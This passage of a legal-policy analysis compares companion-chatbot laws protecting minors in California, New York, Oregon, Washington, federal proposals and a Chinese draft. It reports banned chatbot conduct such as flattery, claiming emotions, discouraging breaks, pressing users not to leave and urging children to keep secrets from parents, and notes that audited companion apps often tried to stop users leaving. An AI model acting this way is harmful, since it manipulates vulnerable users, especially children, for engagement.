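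Adam's Law adopts part of Bernstein's proposal. It requires a company to examine its chatbot before launch, but no official has to approve the result, so a company could conclude that its own chatbot posed little risk and release it.

Independent audits are meant to check such conclusions. The first are due by 1 January 2029, with further audits every two years. Operators also need an audit before making any substantial change that their own assessment shows to be riskier for children. The full reports are confidential. The attorney general receives a summary and can obtain the full report for cause, while the public gets only a high-level summary.

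Until 2032 the audit rule exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, which probably includes most dedicated companion companies. The whole Character.AI app and business sold for little more than $32 million. The audits will therefore apply mainly to OpenAI, Google, Meta and similar companies, although companion apps were the audited apps that most often tried to stop users from leaving.

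For child users, the operator must turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations by default, and must limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent who has linked an account can change these settings. The daily limit covers all of one operator's chatbots combined, so a child who reaches it can still spend two more hours with a competitor's.

Memory is less restricted for users aged 16 and 17. They can reopen old conversations as long as the operator doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. The operator may turn memory on by default if it has effective controls to keep memory from weakening its safety measures. The definition of memory also excludes information needed for a child's safety or preferences, so a chatbot could presumably remember a nut allergy.

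The act then lists 14 kinds of output that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent with children. Some, such as encouraging self-harm, are familiar from earlier laws. Others concern the relationship itself:

- claiming to be conscious, human or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest in the child
- claiming a special understanding of the child because of their relationship
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
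- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship
- praising or flattering the child out of proportion to the context

The rule on flattery has the best experimental support, from work on sycophancy. The rule on breaks would probably cover "one more thing", which Oregon's wording doesn't seem to cover. The rule on emotional support is the hardest to apply. A chatbot that comforts a child after a bad day may encourage her to rely on it simply by doing it well. The operator will have to decide how soon the chatbot should suggest talking to a friend or parent.

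If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It must also keep, for at least three years, conversations that indicate serious self-harm. Families could need those records in court, where they would still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the harm.

Adam's Law repeals SB 243's rules for known minors and replaces them with its own. The repeal has no delayed start, so it appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the replacement duties begin on 1 July. During those months, California's companion statutes would not require operators to give minors break reminders or keep sexually explicit material from them. Operators would be unwise to switch these protections off, because general consumer and product liability law would still apply to them.

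### OpenAI's part in the negotiation

OpenAI helped negotiate California's Adam's Law, which is named after a boy whose parents are suing the company. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, worked with the bill's three authors. A person familiar with the talks described moments of "intense negotiation" but couldn't disclose the disputed points. OpenAI said Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved.

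This was a change of policy. In 2025 OpenAI argued that separate state laws would confuse and burden companies, and favoured a national approach. By the time Adam's Law reached the governor, O'Leary was calling it a future standard for young people's safety. A company that expects states to legislate anyway may prefer one detailed law it has helped to shape, especially if other states copy it.

The bill became milder during the negotiations. Successive summaries on CalMatters' bill tracker show that legislators removed punitive damages, an annual public report by the attorney general on the audits, and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors. The summaries don't show who asked for each change. Like OpenAI, the California Chamber of Commerce sought amendments. Its *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed the March version unless legislators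 amended it, but called the bill an important step in the right direction.

Forlini also reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it doesn't allow users under 18. Under the enacted text, however, if Claude counts as a companion chatbot, Anthropic is exempt from most of the new duties but must still determine users' ages and publicly explain its method.

### New York's twelve banned features

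New York has two companion chatbot laws. The first, in force since November 2025, requires a crisis protocol and notices at the start of an interaction and every three hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, which gives companies about nine weeks to comply.

The enacted version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers far more products than the 2025 law. It applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which almost certainly includes ChatGPT. Operators may not provide a user with any of twelve "unsafe" features unless they have used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. The examples in the table are invented.

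| Banned feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions | "I was so happy when you opened the app" |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | "I'm your best friend" |
| Personal opinions or emotional appeals | "Autumn is my favourite season" |
| Flattery or sycophancy | "Nobody else is as clever as you" |
| Unprompted questions or content about the user's emotions | "Are you feeling lonely tonight?" |
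| Using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from over 12 hours ago | Asking how yesterday's argument with a friend ended |
| Deceiving minors about being a machine | "I'm writing this from my bedroom" |
| Any other feature that the attorney general bans for simulating companionship or deceiving minors | None named in the act |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | Praise for skipping meals |
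| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | "Don't tell your mum about us" |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | Continuing a story instead of showing a crisis message |
| Sexually explicit material | An explicit role-play |

Several of these bans cover harmless conversation. A chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history class suggests that it is a human character. A homework assistant that introduces itself as "your maths tutor" may be implying a professional relationship. The ban on using old health information has no exception for safety, so an assistant suggesting a recipe apparently couldn't consider the nut allergy a child mentioned last week. California's definition of memory avoids that result.

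New York's act also lacks California's phrase "reasonable measures". It bans features that generate such outputs "at any point" during an interaction, and even a carefully trained language model will occasionally flatter someone. Read literally, the act could make a single compliment a violation. The attorney general would probably sue over patterns rather than single outputs, and can write rules to clarify the law, but until it does, companies can rely only on its restraint.

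Gluck made a similar criticism when Hochul signed the bill, saying it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ended and prohibited behaviour began (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called the law the country's strongest on children's AI safety. He isn't a neutral judge, because his organisation helped to develop the bill with the attorney general's office, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*.

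The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* warned that an earlier draft of the act would cover tutoring software, language-learning apps and coding assistants. The final act exempts customer service bots and tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance, but only if they can't respond on other topics. It also exempts systems that businesses use internally, but it has no general exemption for education.

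The law also affects adults, because an operator must withhold the banned features until it has checked a user's age. An adult New Yorker who refuses the check gets a companion without memory or expressions of affection. Until the state's age assurance rules are in effect, the operator must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous. The operator must normally delete the information immediately after the check. It can rely on a user's own word only if the user claims to be a minor.

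### Who can enforce the laws

The states differ almost as much over who can sue as over what companies must do.

| Law | In force | Who can sue | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Injured people | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Injured people | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
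| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general and injured people | Set by the state's Consumer Protection Act |
| New York, S9051B | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and profits |
| California, Adam's Law | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | Public prosecutors and harmed children | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation or $15,000 for an intentional one; actual damages in private suits |

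Oregon's enrolled act sets statutory damages and lets a court award legal fees to a plaintiff who wins. Zweifel-Keegan describes the damages correctly, but Gluck's overview attributes statutory damages to California and Washington and not to Oregon. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* points out that the act gives the attorney general no power to enforce it.

Relying entirely on private suits works poorly for some duties. An Oregon plaintiff must have lost money or property or suffered some other injury. A company that fails to publish its referral count probably injures no one, so nobody may be able to enforce that duty. A missed break reminder raises a similar problem. Minimum damages of $1,000 per violation help where the harm is real but hard to value in money, and the total could grow quickly if a court counted every forbidden message separately.

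Washington's Consumer Protection Act generally lets individuals sue only over an injury to their business or property. A family could perhaps sue over money wasted on a subscription, but probably not over emotional distress alone.

Families can sue under Adam's Law for serious emotional distress, but they have to prove actual harm and have no guaranteed minimum award. A claim for financial harm must exceed $1,000, so a dispute over a few virtual gifts wouldn't qualify. Prosecutors don't face these limits. If an operator negligently left memory on for 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $50 million, far more than the winning bid for the Character.AI app and business.

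Individuals can't sue under New York's new law, although an earlier version would have let them, according to a summary on BillTrack50. The attorney general's remedies are unusually strong because a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. In the Character.AI bankruptcy, by contrast, the states could only cite FTC cases in which companies had to destroy their models.

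A right to sue is also weaker if a company's terms of service require every dispute to go to private arbitration. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, describes a federal bill, introduced on 16 November, that would stop companies from enforcing such terms when a minor has been harmed online. The bill grew out of complaints about the gaming platform Roblox, but a companion chatbot company could use the same terms.

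The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on general consumer protection law. Three of them, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, have chatbot statutes that start in 2027, so their attorneys general may soon be able to sue over new conduct under either kind of law. A missing crisis protocol would be easier to prove than a deceptive claim about safety.

### The GUARD Act and its rival

A federal law could add to these state laws or displace them. The best-known proposal, the GUARD Act, has different rules for companions and other chatbots. According to Senator Josh Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), the bill would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and require all chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged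 in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to commit self-harm or violence.

Under the GUARD Act, a fifteen-year-old could use an assistant for homework but not a virtual friend. The distinction matters more than it does in California, because a company that misclassifies its chatbot might owe a child some safeguards there but would have to exclude the child under the GUARD Act. Amelia Vance of the Public Interest Privacy Center, quoted in K-12 Dive, sees a grey area for school tutoring chatbots that take on a persona.

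The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. Congress Docket's *A bill to require artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures* shows it on the Senate's calendar since 11 May, with no later action. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In mid-November, senators were trying to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill, but the measures Mollenkamp describes concern sexual exploitation, not companion chatbots.

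Apart from free speech, the main objection concerns age checks. The amended bill allows several methods, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says they are still tied to a user's real identity, for example through financial records. Many adults lack current identification or a major bank account, and others may give up a chatbot rather than hand over such records. EFF also expects companies facing large fines to block minors from useful tools, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The bill's broad definition of a chatbot makes that risk real, though the amended definition of a companion is narrower than the original.

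Two days before the committee vote, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced a rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, which would rely on parents instead of a ban. Children under 13 could use chatbots only through family accounts, and teenagers without such an account would get the most protective settings, according to *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill to Protect Kids on AI Chatbot Platforms*, from Schatz's office. Mitchell (2026), in *Hawley’s AI Chatbot Bill Expected to Pass Committee*, reports that OpenAI supported the CHATBOT Act and that it wouldn't require age verification. A twelve-year-old could therefore avoid the family account by claiming to be an adult.

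### Would federal law displace state law?

The two bills differ on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The GUARD Act would preserve state laws "at least as protective" of chatbot users (quoted in Duball, *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*). ITIF complains that this would leave companies with a patchwork of state rules. The CHATBOT Act would override state laws that conflict with it, though states could still pass their own protections for children under 13.

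Even the federal GUARD Act's generous wording could cause disputes. California's Adam's Law lets a fourteen-year-old use a companion chatbot with its memory turned off, but the GUARD Act would bar her from using one at all, so a company could comply with the state law and still break the federal one. Adam's Law would then matter mostly for chatbots that count as companions under California's definition but not the federal one, which might include ChatGPT.

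Broader preemption is also possible. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to recommend a federal law that would override state AI laws that conflict with his policy, but not child safety protections. An executive order can't override state statutes by itself. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft from September that would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies. The draft's effect on companion chatbot statutes would depend on whether Congress treated them as AI laws or child safety laws.

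### China's proposal for humanlike AI

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft national measures in December 2025. The draft covers services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication and interact emotionally with people in China. Companion apps plainly fit this definition, but an assistant that only answers factual questions probably doesn't, because the definition requires emotional interaction.

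The draft would protect adults as well as children. Providers could not design their services to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence. They would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and could not obstruct anyone who wanted to leave. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation. Minors would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship, and providers could not simulate an elderly user's relatives. A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a security assessment.

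Some of these duties fit the evidence on companions better than most American rules do, since the strongest data on chatbots pleading with users not to leave come from adults. But providers would also have to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, which means continuously analysing intimate conversations. Having people take over conversations would be expensive at scale, and some users might stop mentioning suicide if they knew a stranger would join the chat. These terms are from the draft, and binding rules may differ.

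### The example app

From July 2027, the example app's company will have to change its product substantially to keep its teenage users in California. It must use the phone's age signal, and on the web it will need a more reliable age check than a typed date of birth. For a thirteen-year-old whose parent hasn't linked an account, the app won't carry anything over from earlier conversations or send notifications, and it will stop the chat after an hour in one session or two hours in a day.

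The app can't send the morning check-in as a push notification by default. The character could still ask about the child's mood when she opens the app, but the company would have to keep it from encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support or suggesting that she come back every day. The character could not say that it missed her, because that would be claiming an emotion. The app may keep its levels because Adam's Law, unlike Oregon's law, has no general ban on rewards. It may also keep the gift shop, as long as the character never presents a gift as necessary to their friendship.

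The company should keep the "trauma therapist" away from children. It must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to treat a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and regulated as a medical device. It will also need a crisis protocol, parental controls, a public child safety policy and a way for outsiders to report incidents. It must assess the risks before its next substantial update. Because its revenue is below $500 million, it won't need an audit before 2032.

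The company could avoid nearly all this work by raising the minimum age to 18. It would still have to check ages, publish how it does so and meet SB 243's duties, but adults could keep their characters' memories and morning messages. For a small company with few teenage subscribers, this would probably be the cheapest choice. Adam's Law may therefore keep many teenagers off companion apps, even though it doesn't ban teenagers from using them, and leave them with the general-purpose chatbots whose makers can afford to comply.
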